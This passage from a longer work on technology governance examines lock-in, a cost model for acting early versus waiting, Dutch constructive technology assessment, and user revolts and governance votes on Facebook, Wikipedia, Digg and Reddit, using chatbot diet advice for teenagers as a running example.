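Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets usually escape bad choices because investors can profit from a better product. If a superior keyboard really repaid its cost in ten days, someone should have made a fortune from it. Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for products but little bearing on laws and institutions. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for a fairer regulator, and citizens generally can't opt out of a law the way dissatisfied customers can leave a company.

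Pierson gives several more reasons why politics is prone to lock-in. Politicians tend to think short-term, and the procedures for changing laws usually favour the status quo. It is hard to tell whether a policy is working, so mistaken beliefs about it can last. People who gain authority may use it to change the rules to their own advantage, making themselves harder to challenge later.

Outsiders' own organizations can benefit from the same persistence. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on large American voluntary associations, most of which had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that level a century or more later. These groups were already unusually successful, so the figure is weak evidence about the prospects of a small campaign. But it suggests that once a group has done the work of organizing on a large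 scale, it may last long enough to see a slow dispute through.

### Acting now or waiting

Lock-in makes delay expensive, but acting early costs money too and may turn out to have been unnecessary. A simple calculation helps to compare the two. Suppose that a developer is considering a rule against giving calorie targets to teenagers. Adopting it now costs C0. If the developer waits, there is a chance, q, that the rule proves needed. In that case people suffer some harm in the meantime, H, and the developer must then pay a higher price to make the change, C1, which is Collingridge's control cost. On average:

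- acting now costs C0
- waiting costs q × (H + C1)

If, for illustration, C0 is 10, q is 20 per cent, H is 20 and C1 is 60, then waiting costs 0.2 × (20 + 60), or 16. Acting now costs 10, so it is the better choice.

There may also be a third option. Suppose that spending 1 unit today would keep the later cost of change at 20 instead of 60. The developer might, for instance, warn app makers in their contracts that calorie targets could be withdrawn. The total is then 1 + 0.2 × (20 + 20), or 9, which is the cheapest of the three. The best choice changes with the probability that the rule will be needed:

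| Chance that the rule proves needed | Act now | Wait | Wait, but pay 1 to keep change cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| 40% | 10 | 32 | 17 |

With these figures, simply waiting is best when the chance is below 2.5 per cent, and acting now is best when it is above 22.5 per cent. In between, the developer should pay to keep the choice reversible. But that advice is fairly fragile. At a 20 per cent chance, it holds only if the payment keeps the later cost below 25. If app makers ignore the warning and the later cost climbs to 40, the total becomes 13, which is more than acting at the start would have cost.

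In this calculation, a company and its critics can disagree even when they accept the same facts, because the company pays C0 and C1 but most of the harm falls on teenagers. If the only options are to act or to wait, someone who counts the harm as well as the company's costs would act once q exceeds 12.5 per cent. A company that ignores the harm would wait until q exceeds about 16.7 per cent. Outsiders can narrow the gap between these thresholds by making the harm expensive for the company, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

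### When the early rule is the mistake

So far the calculation has counted only the 10 units wasted on an unnecessary rule, but such a rule may also do harm. Families who could have used a sensible menu would go without one, and somebody would have to campaign for repeal. If W is the cost of living with an unneeded rule and then getting rid of it, the cost of acting now is C0 + (1 − q) × W. With W at 10 and q still at 20 per cent, that comes to 18, so waiting, at 16, is now better than acting. The reversible option, at 9, is still the best.

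The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument for waiting in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. If nobody can restore a valley once it has been developed, and people will later know more about what it is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because it preserves the chance to use that knowledge. This holds even for a planner who does not mind taking risks. Waiting has this value only if people learn something useful in the meantime and can still act on it.

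For AI norms, the argument can support either acting early or waiting. Once thousands of apps depend on calorie targets, that dependence is hard to undo, which favours an early rule. A statute that bans the targets may also be hard to undo, which favours waiting. An early rule with an expiry date avoids some of this difficulty. If the expiry date reduced W from 10 to 2, acting now would cost 11.6, again less than simply waiting.

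If a rule is easy to repeal, its mistakes do less damage, but its opponents can also remove it when it is working well. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had issued in October 2023. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expected the European Union's AI Act to be much harder to amend as a whole, though it includes ways to update certain key provisions.

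### When delay multiplies the cost

Kolt and colleagues also make a stronger argument for acting early. In a complex system, whose many parts affect one another, the case for intervening may weaken with time because the intervention stops working, even though people usually assume the case grows as evidence accumulates. They compare this to a pandemic. Closing a border can be very effective while there are few infections, even though little is known about the disease. Months later the evidence is much better, but the disease is already everywhere and closing the border achieves little.

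This goes further than Collingridge's dilemma, in which late control is slow and expensive but may still succeed. Kolt and colleagues add that the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early action, such as extra safeguards on a model, often only add up. Suppose that the combined cost of harm and later change starts at 80, as before, and that q stays at 20 per cent. If the combined cost rises by 10 with each year of delay, the average cost of waiting goes from 16 to 18 and then to 20. If it doubles each year, the average goes from 16 to 32 and then to 64. A regulator who spends two years gathering better evidence may do little damage in the first case and a great deal in the second.

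Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. They draw this principle from other fields and leave its application to particular AI systems for later work. How well the principle applies probably depends on how the harm spreads. A bad diet plan mainly harms the teenager who follows it, so the damage would tend to grow with the number of users. A fault in a model that also helps to run power or water systems could cause failures in other systems, which is much closer to a pandemic.

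## Constructive technology assessment: bringing outsiders into design

If a technology is easiest to change while engineers are still designing it, outsiders need a way to take part in the design. Dutch researchers and officials developed constructive technology assessment (CTA) in the 1980s to give them one. It brings users, campaign groups and regulators together with the people building a technology, early and repeatedly, so that objections can change the technology itself.

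In ordinary technology assessment, experts work out the likely consequences of a technology that has already been designed and report to a government or parliament. Some assessments also collect the public's opinions, but their main purpose is still to shape policy, as Schot points out in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (2001). An ordinary assessment of chatbot diet advice would test the finished product and recommend rules for it. In CTA, clinicians, parents and app makers would meet the developer before it had decided whether the chatbot should write diet plans.

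In his encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, Johan Schot, a historian of technology who helped develop the approach, describes the arrangement it was meant to replace. Designers in laboratories are largely free to tinker without thinking about social effects, and regulators later limit how people may use the results. When something goes wrong, designers tend to blame how people use the product. Users reply that nobody should have been allowed to sell it, and ask the government for protection.

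### From a policy memorandum to the Rathenau Institute

The idea grew partly out of Dutch worries about microelectronics. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *A lot can change in 35 years*, the Rathenau Commission advised the Netherlands to study the technology's social consequences systematically and to involve citizens in discussing them. Heated disputes over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction made the advice seem more urgent.

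In a 1984 policy memorandum, the Dutch government asked for a new kind of technology assessment. Besides predicting effects, assessors were to help people work out what they needed from a technology and feed those needs into decisions as the technology developed. In 1986 the minister of education and science founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA) to do this work.

People disagreed from the start about whom NOTA should serve. Some thought ministries or Parliament should come first, and others wanted it to organize public debates. CTA came from a third group, which wanted NOTA to influence the development of technology directly. One NOTA study recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1 per cent of its money on assessments that would inform decisions from the outset. Such a rule would give assessors a steady income that did not depend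 on a company's goodwill.

A 1992 evaluation concluded that NOTA should concentrate on Parliament and public debate. It became the Rathenau Institute in 1994 and afterward did CTA only occasionally. A 1993 debate on genetically modified animals already showed its new style of work. A panel of 15 lay people spent three days questioning experts they had invited, then wrote a closing statement. Today the institute describes its job as stimulating public debate, supporting political decisions and explaining how the science system works. This shift was reasonable for a public body, but it left CTA without an organization whose main task was to bring outsiders into design.

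### Who takes part and what they negotiate

Schot sorts the participants by role. Some develop or pay for the technology. Others, such as users, citizens and workers, experience its effects. Regulators make rules and are supposed to represent a general interest. Somebody also has to bring these people together and keep the discussion going. This is usually a university group or an assessment agency, because it has less at stake in the result than a company. Consumer organizations could do it too, but they often lack the time, money or technical knowledge.

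They negotiate mainly over the designers' assumptions, which researchers in this field call scripts. Every design contains guesses about who will use it, what they will use it for, and who will deal with any problems. Early telephone companies assumed that customers wanted a practical tool for business and the household, so they tried to discourage chatting and only later recognized it as a large market. A developer whose chatbot gives out calorie targets on request may likewise be assuming that the person asking is a healthy adult.

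The negotiation should begin early and continue after people start using the technology, because some effects appear only then. Designs must therefore allow later changes, much as Collingridge advised. Schot mentions a waste disposal site designed so that engineers could reduce its risks later, which gave them and social groups time to agree on what counted as a safe site.

Constructive technology assessment requires the designers to be present. In 1995, residents of the Dutch city of Groningen held four intensive workshops on traffic congestion and came up with several innovative and feasible traffic systems, but the engineers who designed the city's traffic system did not attend. In Schot's view, their absence defeated the essential purpose of the exercise, however good the residents' ideas were.

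### Three strategies

Meetings are only one way of doing CTA. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip (1997) identify three general strategies: technology forcing, strategic niche management and loci for alignment.

In technology forcing, a government sets a goal that existing products cannot meet and leaves companies to find a way. California did this in 1990 with its zero-emission vehicle mandate, which gave carmakers strict deadlines and penalties for missing them. Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, used patent and sales data to follow the companies' behaviour until 2013. Carmakers combined technical work with political lobbying, and some opposed the rule or tried to slow it down. Over time, they moved towards strategies that supported the change. The mandate was probably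 one cause among several, since much else happened to cars and batteries in those 23 years and regulators revised the programme in 1996. Technology forcing does not require the parties to meet, but Schot counts it as CTA if the rule gets developers, users and regulators to respond to one another.

Strategic niche management means trying out a technology in a protected setting, or niche, before it has to compete in the open market. *Experimenting for sustainable transport*, a 2002 book that Schot co-wrote, describes an experiment with electric vehicles on the German island of Rügen that tested the latest components. The book concludes that a niche needs broad involvement from users and outsiders to succeed, which makes sense, because a trial confined to batteries and motors would reveal little about how people want to travel.

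Loci for alignment are places where different groups can meet and adjust their plans to one another. A series of Dutch meetings about meat substitutes in the 1990s is an example.

All three strategies could apply to the case of the dieting teenager. A legislature could require chatbots to pass a test on disordered eating by a certain date. A developer could try out a diet feature with a few clinics before offering it to everyone. It could also meet clinicians, parents and app makers every few months.

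### Schot's three tests

Schot proposes judging a CTA exercise by anticipation, reflexivity and social learning. Anticipation means regularly looking for social effects during both design and use, which requires more than ordinary market research. Carmakers invite drivers to try the latest model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration, then conclude that drivers want more of all three. They don't ask whether the drivers would prefer a different way of getting about.

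Reflexivity is the ability to see that a technical choice is also a social one, and to act accordingly. A team would show reflexivity if it recognized that a calorie calculator also makes the chatbot a source of medical guidance for children, and treated this as part of the design problem.

Social learning has two levels. In first-order learning, people find out more about existing wishes and rules and adapt the design to them. They might learn, for instance, that families want menus they can afford. In second-order learning, people question the wishes and rules themselves. The developer might ask why it thought an instant diet plan was helpful, and a clinician might reconsider whether refusing all numbers really protects anyone.

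These tests concern the process, so an exercise could pass all of them and still produce a bad norm, as Schot accepts. In CTA, the participants are supposed to decide what is desirable, so it does not begin with a fixed goal such as less pollution or more privacy. He assumes that better technology will follow in the long run, and the Dutch cases offer only a limited test of that assumption.

### What the Dutch exercises achieved

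NOTA's PRISMA project encouraged companies to adopt cleaner technologies. Some companies began to measure their environmental effects and consider them in design, and ministries shifted their attention from filtering pollution to preventing it. However, PRISMA came to favour small changes that were easy to adopt. The more radical designs, which would have involved talking to environmental groups and users, did not appear.

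The government's Sustainable Technology Programme began in 1993 with much larger ambitions. Its planners thought that production and consumption would have to use resources 10 to 50 times more efficiently over the next half-century. At least one of its main initiators conceived of it as CTA, yet users and citizens took no part in most of its projects. Managers felt pressure to produce concrete technical options that would attract businesses, the only source of lasting funds. The people running the projects had no training in CTA and saw the problems as strictly technical.

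The project on novel protein foods was an exception. It aimed to find appealing meat substitutes that would relieve pressure on the environment, and the food companies Unilever and Gist Brocades supported it. Representatives of companies, universities, supermarkets, ministries, consumers and environmental organizations met three times. They agreed on minimum standards for the substitutes and described the likely market. The exercise also showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, which helped redirect research. Several of the companies and universities then started new research programmes, but these included no arrangement for outsiders to stay involved.

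Schot treats the consultation on expanding Rotterdam's harbour as CTA in practice, although it was not designed as such. The government had recently pushed through an unpopular freight railway to Germany, and critics accused it of being out of touch. In April 1996 the cabinet announced a year of open debate on whether the harbour needed more space. Proposals ranged from no expansion to 2,000 hectares. The organizers reported general agreement that the harbour would be short of about 1,000 hectares by 2018, but the non-governmental organizations involved disagreed, arguing that harbour companies wasted land because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up polluted ground.

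The government decided to build, but it also ordered studies of the consequences and of whether some polluting activities could move out of the harbour. Schot believes it would never have ordered these studies without the open debate. The organizers' report included participants' ideas for ferries, bicycle buses and underground freight pipelines. Still, 71 per cent of the participants surveyed said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. Their belief seems reasonable, since they had no direct part in the final decision. Many senior officials and industry representatives had stayed out of the open discussion and given their views only after it ended.

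Schot's assessment of the three exercises can be put side by side:

| Exercise | Anticipation | Reflexivity | Social learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | More regular measurement of environmental effects | Did not develop | Companies learned to treat the environment as a business matter |
| Novel protein foods | Yes, including consumers' likely reactions | Partly, but with food habits treated as fixed | First-order only |
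| Rotterdam harbour | Yes, throughout the planning | Yes | Both levels |

Schot advocates CTA, and nobody ran a comparison without it, so his verdicts may be generous. The harbour consultation did best on his tests, but most of its participants felt they had achieved little, so a process can evidently teach people a lot without giving them much power.

Outsiders' input had the most effect when it reached someone who could act on it and had a reason to. The companies in the protein meetings had research budgets and needed a product that people would eat. The Dutch cabinet wanted to avoid another dispute like the one over the railway. Participants had less effect on the larger questions, such as what people should value in food or whether to build the harbour at all.

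CTA then lapsed because little required anyone to continue it. NOTA's priorities changed, the technology programme depended on business funding, and the protein meetings ended when their document was finished. All of this input was advisory. Reserving a share of subsidies, as NOTA had proposed, might have kept some of the work going after its supporters moved on.

### Scenario workshops on nanotechnology

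In the 2000s, researchers applied CTA to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. They faced an early form of Collingridge's dilemma, since many of the products did not exist yet. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (te Kulve and Rip, 2011) argues that organizers therefore need to prepare extensively before anyone meets.

Organizers should study where the technology seems to be heading and whether companies are willing to discuss it. Monsanto refused to talk to civil society groups about its genetically modified products, while DuPont worked with the campaign group Environmental Defense on a way to assess the risks of nanomaterials. Organizers should choose participants partly for their role in the industry, and look for influential parties that others might overlook, such as the insurer Swiss Re, whose 2004 report helped make the risks of nanoparticles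 a legitimate concern.

The organizers then write scenarios, short accounts of how events might unfold from the present. The scenarios for food packaging started from a stalemate in which producers and retailers hesitated to invest because they did not know how consumers or regulators would react. In one scenario, researchers and companies collaborate but produce only a few specialized products. In another, the prospect of strict regulation drives small companies away, while large ones welcome the certainty and proceed cautiously. In a third, a new consortium invites consumer organizations and risk researchers to join, which gives them some influence over the products. Participants can use the scenarios to see how their plans depend on what others do.

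The Dutch national nanotechnology programme supported almost twenty workshops of this general kind. They tended to be less successful when participants had little at stake. In one set, fifty people attended four afternoon workshops on lab-on-a-chip devices, which are miniature laboratories for uses such as medical tests. About 85 per cent later said they had adjusted their scenarios, and 75 per cent said they now took more people and issues into account in their work. Groups that included outsiders did better than groups made up only of scientists and businesses. These are participants' own reports, however, and there was little evidence that anyone had changed what they did, though most said they intended to.

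### Firms, experts and citizens

Practitioners disagree about whether CTA is supposed to be democratic. ZSI's *Constructive Technology Assessment* describes CTA's aim as democratizing innovation by involving stakeholders and potential users directly. Robinson (2024) says in *Constructive technology assessment* that it emphasizes helping people reflect and work out their strategies as a new technology develops. Schot says its proponents have not made democracy a prominent goal, although he expects CTA to make design more democratic anyway.

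The charge that CTA favours firms and experts is largely fair in these cases. Most of the Sustainable Technology Programme excluded ordinary people, and organizations spoke for consumers in the protein meetings. A parents' association might represent the family of a dieting fifteen-year-old quite well, but it would still have to guess what asking a chatbot for help is like for the teenager.

Inviting more citizens is not enough to solve the problem. An evaluation of British public discussions about nanotechnology, which te Kulve and Rip cite, found that the discussions improved understanding between scientists and the public but had no clear links to policy, and it recommended involving more decision-makers. Organizers who want results therefore have good reason to invite powerful participants, such as the large retailers in food packaging, but this can easily leave less room for everyone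 else. The British experience suggests that citizens need those decision-makers to commit, before the discussion starts, to at least answering each recommendation in public.

Outsiders who take part in design may also be blamed for the results. Schot hopes that everyone affected will share responsibility for a technology and its effects. A company could use this shared responsibility to deflect blame, by pointing out that parents and psychologists had helped to design the chatbot that harmed a child. Critics who expect this may prefer to campaign from outside.

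### The speed of AI

Interest in applying these methods to AI is growing. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) lists CTA among the available approaches and describes how assessors are adapting older methods to fast-moving technologies. The American Psychological Association's review of OpenAI's draft rules for teenagers resembled CTA in that it took place before the rules were final. But OpenAI chose the reviewer, and a review of a draft is much narrower than a negotiation among several groups.

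A common objection is that AI moves too fast for any of this. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a report from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, sets out the objection at length. OpenAI's o1 and Deep Research drafted the report, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. It concerns responsible innovation, a newer approach related to CTA that asks innovators to anticipate effects, include the public, reflect on their own assumptions and change course when necessary. These activities take time and openness. The report tests them against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while companies guard their secrets and governments race for advantage.

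It argues that under those conditions, public consultation and ethics boards could not keep up with monthly jumps in capability. It finds early signs of this in real events, such as technology companies cutting their ethics teams. It concludes that responsible innovation is not obsolete but is not enough alone, and suggests adding measures such as international treaties, inspectors and licences for large training runs.

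This argument combines speed with secrecy and rivalry, which are different problems. Speed may be the easiest to address. The protein group met three times, and each lab-on-a-chip workshop took an afternoon, plus a longer period of preparation. Frequent releases also create more chances to intervene. Rotterdam could decide only once whether to build its new harbour, but a developer that releases several models a year can reconsider its rules on dieting each time. A standing panel could comment on every release if somebody paid its members and gave them early access.

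Secrecy is harder to overcome, because outsiders cannot negotiate over a design they know nothing about. Competition is also a serious obstacle. Schot admits that CTA will slow some design processes, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. A legal requirement on all developers would reduce that disadvantage, which is one reason to combine meetings with technology forcing.

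The objection is strongest for decisions that a company must make within days, such as how to respond when a model in training shows a dangerous new ability. It is much weaker for ordinary norms. More than two years passed between the early tests with invented teenagers and Anthropic's instruction on disordered eating, enough time for many meetings.

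## User revolts and user votes on social media

Constructive technology assessment depends on someone inviting outsiders to take part. Social media users have mostly acted without an invitation, by protesting, threatening to leave or shutting down parts of a site, although Facebook gave them a vote between 2009 and 2012. In *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*, Steinsson (2025) compared episodes on Facebook, Wikipedia, and two sites where users share links and vote on them, Digg and Reddit, to find out when such pressure works. Steinsson concluded that users are strongest while a platform is young, and that they lose most of their power unless they secure it early.

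### Steinsson's theory

Sverrir Steinsson, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, observes that people join a platform mainly for the other people on it. A new platform has few users and several rivals, so losing a large group could make it fail, and its owners have good reason to give way when users object. Once everyone's friends are on the same platform, anyone who leaves alone loses touch with them, and most people can't organize a group to leave together. The sources of lock-in that Pierson describes then keep users on the platform. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, users' "voice" carries little weight when the company knows they have no realistic "exit".

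Steinsson derives three hypotheses from this. Platforms respond more to users in their early years. Users who build their power into a platform's institutions early keep it as the platform grows. As platforms become more important to society and the economy, they respond more to businesses and governments, which can still hurt them through boycotts, lawsuits and regulation. Users of a large platform then have to work through advertisers or legislators, and they compete with everyone else who wants something from the company.

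These are only tendencies. Steinsson limits them to platforms that operate in democracies and want to grow, and adds that they might hold only where users supply the content for free.

### Facebook's retreats, 2006 to 2011

In 2006 Facebook introduced the News Feed, which gathers friends' activity on one page, and more than 700,000 users joined groups protesting it. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, quickly promised better privacy controls. A year later, users and the campaign group MoveOn objected to Beacon, which showed people's purchases on other websites to their friends without asking first. Facebook withdrew the feature in less than a month. In 2010 Facebook made users' friends and interests public, and after another revolt it let them opt out.

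These were partial victories. Facebook kept the News Feed, continued to collect the Beacon data without displaying it, and still made most information public by default after the 2010 revolt. Steinsson uses a fairly low standard, counting a revolt as successful if it leads the platform to adjust its policies in line with the protesters' wishes.

Internal messages that came out in antitrust lawsuits are better evidence. By early 2011 Facebook's main competitor, Myspace, was collapsing, with traffic down 44 per cent in a year. That summer Facebook began removing users' ability to take their names off other people's photos. It shelved the change in response to reports that Google was building a rival network, Google+. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, told colleagues, "For the first time, we have real competition and consumers have real choice".

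The messages suggest that Facebook was cautious because its users now had somewhere else to go. It was seven years old by then and had hundreds of millions of users, so youth or small size can't explain its caution. Users may therefore regain some power long after a platform's early years if a serious rival appears.

### The Facebook votes, 2009 to 2012

In February 2009 Facebook introduced new terms of service that seemed to give it some ownership of what users had posted, even after they deleted their profiles. It announced the change only on a company blog, as Ramasastry recounts in *The Failure of Facebook's Voter Experiment* (2009). About 150,000 users joined a protest group, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) by EPIC, an American privacy organization, and Facebook restored the old terms. EPIC had also been preparing a complaint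 to the Federal Trade Commission, as it noted in *Facebook Seeks Vote on Site Governance* (2009), so fear of a regulator may have contributed to this apparent victory for users.

On 26 February Facebook (2009) promised its users a part in writing the rules. It would publish draft policies, take comments for 30 days and hold a vote if enough people were interested. It took 7,000 comments to trigger a vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active registered users took part. With 175 million users at the time, that quorum came to 52.5 million people, as Scientific American (2009) calculated. Zuckerberg defended the high quorum as a way to stop a small minority from making binding decisions. Decisions about products were outside the system, provided they were consistent with the policies, so users could not have called a vote on the News Feed itself.

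Facebook published twelve drafts under this system, according to *A Democracy called Facebook?* (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, 2018). The first draft, which introduced the system, went to a vote automatically. Only two of the other eleven received 7,000 comments.

| Vote | Active users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | 665,654 | 0.33% | 74% for the new documents |
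| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against |

Facebook followed the majority in 2009 even though the vote missed its quorum. But voters had approved Facebook's own proposal, so the company was only doing what it already wanted, as Adi Robertson pointed out in The Verge in 2018. The company said it would consider lowering the threshold for later votes, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009). Three years later it had not changed the process.

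Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, triggered the June 2012 vote by campaigning to collect the 7,000 comments it required. Voters rejected Facebook's new privacy documents by a wide margin, but within hours of the polls closing the company announced that it was adopting them (Silicon Republic, *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*).

In November Facebook proposed to end voting. The proposal would also let it combine users' data with data from Instagram, the photo-sharing service it had just bought. The quorum was 30 per cent of 1.06 billion users, or 318 million votes, but users cast only 668,872. Of those who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, confirmed the count the next day and announced that the changes would take effect immediately (Schrage, 2012, *Our Site Governance Vote*).

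Steinsson notes that internal Facebook research had found in early 2012 that Google+ was no longer meaningful competition. The timing fits the theory but does not prove a causal link. It also fits Facebook's own explanation, which was in effect that others now held the company to account. When the June vote opened, Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that regulators had added "a new layer of accountability" since 2009. He listed a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that required regular privacy audits, an audit by the Irish data protection authority, and the oversight that came with a stock-market listing.

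### Why so few people voted

A common explanation was apathy. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* concluded that many users didn't really care about the right they were losing. The votes gave them little reason to care. In 2009 it took about an hour to work out how the old and new documents differed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012 one document was 37,000 characters long and had no summary. Users could vote only on the whole package, not on particular clauses.

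Many people also never heard about the votes. In June 2012 Facebook notified only the 2 million users who followed its governance page, about 0.2 per cent of all users, as Schaeffer (2012) complained in *Your Voice–Your Vote?* After criticism, it emailed more than a billion people about the December vote, a spokesperson told Talking Points Memo (*Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*). The number of votes almost doubled, although the proposal to abolish voting probably also gave people more reason to take part. Facebook had promoted the 2009 vote with messages at the top of every profile, advertisements and reminders, according to Adweek's *Facebook Governance Results*, but only about one user in 300 voted.

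Engelmann and colleagues studied 5,269 comments that users left under four Facebook posts around the final vote. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and sorted the eleven resulting topics into three themes. Users complained that Facebook had not told them about the vote. They demanded that it move the vote to an outside website, which Schrems had set up. They also posted declarations, many copied and pasted, forbidding Facebook to use their data without written consent. One person had spent six days telling friends about the vote and said that over 99 per cent of them had not known about it. Others found Facebook's message in a spam folder or a little-used inbox after the polls had closed.

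The researchers blame the design of the process and the way Facebook ran it. Users had to read the documents, comment on a separate page, install an app and then vote, and Facebook cut some of the comment periods from 30 days to 14 or 7. It did not answer complaints about poor notice or correct the widespread belief that it owned users' work. The comments are good evidence that some interested people heard too late, but they can't show why a billion others stayed away, because only people who had found the posts could comment. The researchers also removed all non-Latin characters, which would have excluded comments in languages such as Arabic and Hindi.

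Better notice would not have been enough to reach the quorum. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that Facebook could have used the methods it had tested on real elections. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, it showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, which sent an estimated 340,000 extra people to the polls, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A Facebook Experiment Increased Real World Election Turnout*. The same effect among 1.06 billion users would have produced about 6 million more votes, nine times the actual turnout in December 2012 but only about 2 per cent of the quorum. The comparison is rough, since clicking in an app takes less effort than going to a polling station, but the effect would have to be about fifty times larger to reach the quorum.

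The quorum was out of reach from the beginning. In April 2009 Facebook needed 90 times as many votes as it received, and by December 2012 it needed 475 times as many. Almost the same number of people voted both times, so the growth of the user base accounts for nearly all of the change. But even if Facebook had stayed at 200 million users, the last vote would still have needed 90 times as many votes. Under the same rule, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would need to cast 360 million votes to settle a question such as how it should answer a teenager who is dieting.

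Such a distant quorum also discourages voting, since people who expect the result not to count have little reason to spend an hour reading the documents. Low turnout is therefore poor evidence of apathy. One user argued that more than 650,000 votes were ample because pollsters need only a few thousand answers (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook vote results*). But the voters had selected themselves and may have been angrier than other users. A random sample of a few thousand users would have given Facebook a better idea of what people wanted, with much less effort than a worldwide vote.

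Facebook gave a different reason for ending the system. Schrage (2012) wrote in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. He had a point, because the share of users who had to comment to force a vote fell from one in 25,000 when the system began to about one in 150,000 by the end. An organized campaign could therefore force a vote with copied text. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* notes that growth had made the trigger too easy to reach and the quorum harder to meet. Facebook could have adjusted both thresholds and kept the vote.

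Facebook kept the comment system, which was only advisory. By June 2012 it had processed more than 150,000 comments and, by its own account, made dozens of substantive changes in response. Engelmann and colleagues thought the comments had little or no influence on decisions. Both accounts may be true. The example Facebook gave in December was clearer wording about sharing data with affiliated companies, and it went ahead with the sharing.

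### Wikipedia's editors

On Wikipedia, users won lasting power. Anyone may copy the encyclopedia and start a rival version, called a fork. In February 2002, when Wikipedia was a year old, an influential editor of the Spanish edition started a fork because he feared the site would carry advertising. He persuaded the core of the small Spanish community to join him, and six months later the fork had about six times as many entries as the original. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, then committed the site to having no advertisements, and most of the Spanish editors came back. The editors secured this promise when it still meant giving up little money. By 2013, one estimate put the value of Wikipedia's advertising space as high as $5 billion a year.

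Wales lost most of his authority in stages. In 2003 he created an Arbitration Committee to settle disputes that he had no time for. Six years later the committee found that he had broken the rules by banning a popular administrator, and he gave up his power to block users. In 2010, after Fox News reported on pornographic images on the site, he removed pictures without waiting for the editors to decide. About three-quarters of participants in a vote wanted to strip him of his powers, and prominent editors threatened to leave. He then gave up nearly all the powers he had left.

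Another revolt, in 2006, failed. Conservative users who thought Wikipedia was biased founded two rival encyclopedias, and Wikipedia changed nothing in response. Steinsson attributes this partly to timing, since the site was already large, but it was larger still in 2010, when the editors defeated Wales. The conservatives' lack of standing in the community, which he also mentions, seems more important. They were mostly new editors, so they could not persuade the people who did most of the work to leave.

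### Digg's users and Reddit's moderators

Digg's users could ruin the site by leaving, but they couldn't make it drop a redesign they disliked. In 2007 they posted a leaked key for copying HD-DVD discs. Digg deleted the posts after a legal threat, then restored them when users rebelled, despite the risk of a lawsuit. In 2010 it showed a redesign, Version 4, to its top users, who criticized it strongly. Digg released it anyway and refused to bring back the old version. Users began filling the site with links to Reddit, and most eventually moved there.

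Digg was vulnerable and faced a credible threat that users would leave, but it ignored the threat, so users' power to punish a platform does not guarantee that its managers will respond. The revolt may have sped up a decline that was already under way. By the figures Steinsson cites, Reddit had more visitors than Digg by May 2010, and Digg did not release Version 4 until August.

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's topic forums, called subreddits, and can close them to the public. In 2015 moderators of several major subreddits did so after Reddit fired Victoria Taylor, a popular employee. The chief executive, Ellen Pao, apologized and then resigned. In 2021 a similar protest over the hiring of an administrator quickly ended that person's employment.

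In 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which other programs use to exchange data with the site. This threatened the independent apps that many moderators relied on. Almost 7,000 subreddits, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science, went private on 12 June, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, compared the moderators to "landed gentry", threatened to replace them and waited for the protest to end.

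Huffman seems to have judged the threat of users leaving correctly. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) found that the closure of the independent apps on 1 July had no discernible effect on the platform. People who had left Reddit in earlier disputes had found that other sites struggled to offer the same variety of communities, according to research described in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020).

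Steinsson suggests that the 2023 protest failed because ordinary users cared little about API prices, and that simple demands, such as firing someone, are easier to organize around. The size of the concession probably mattered too. Replacing an executive or an administrator was a small concession for Reddit, while dropping the API charges would have upset its plan to make money from companies collecting its data to train AI.

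### Businesses and governments

Outside attention often led Reddit to make changes that its users had been unable to secure. Users had already been arguing about a subreddit devoted to sexualized pictures of underage girls when CNN reported on it in September 2011. Reddit's management defended the forum on air but banned it less than two weeks later. Copies soon appeared, and Reddit let them stay. Steinsson finds the same sequence in several later bans and infers that management was worried about advertisers and legal trouble. Facebook similarly tightened its hate speech rules soon after advertisers began a boycott in 2020.

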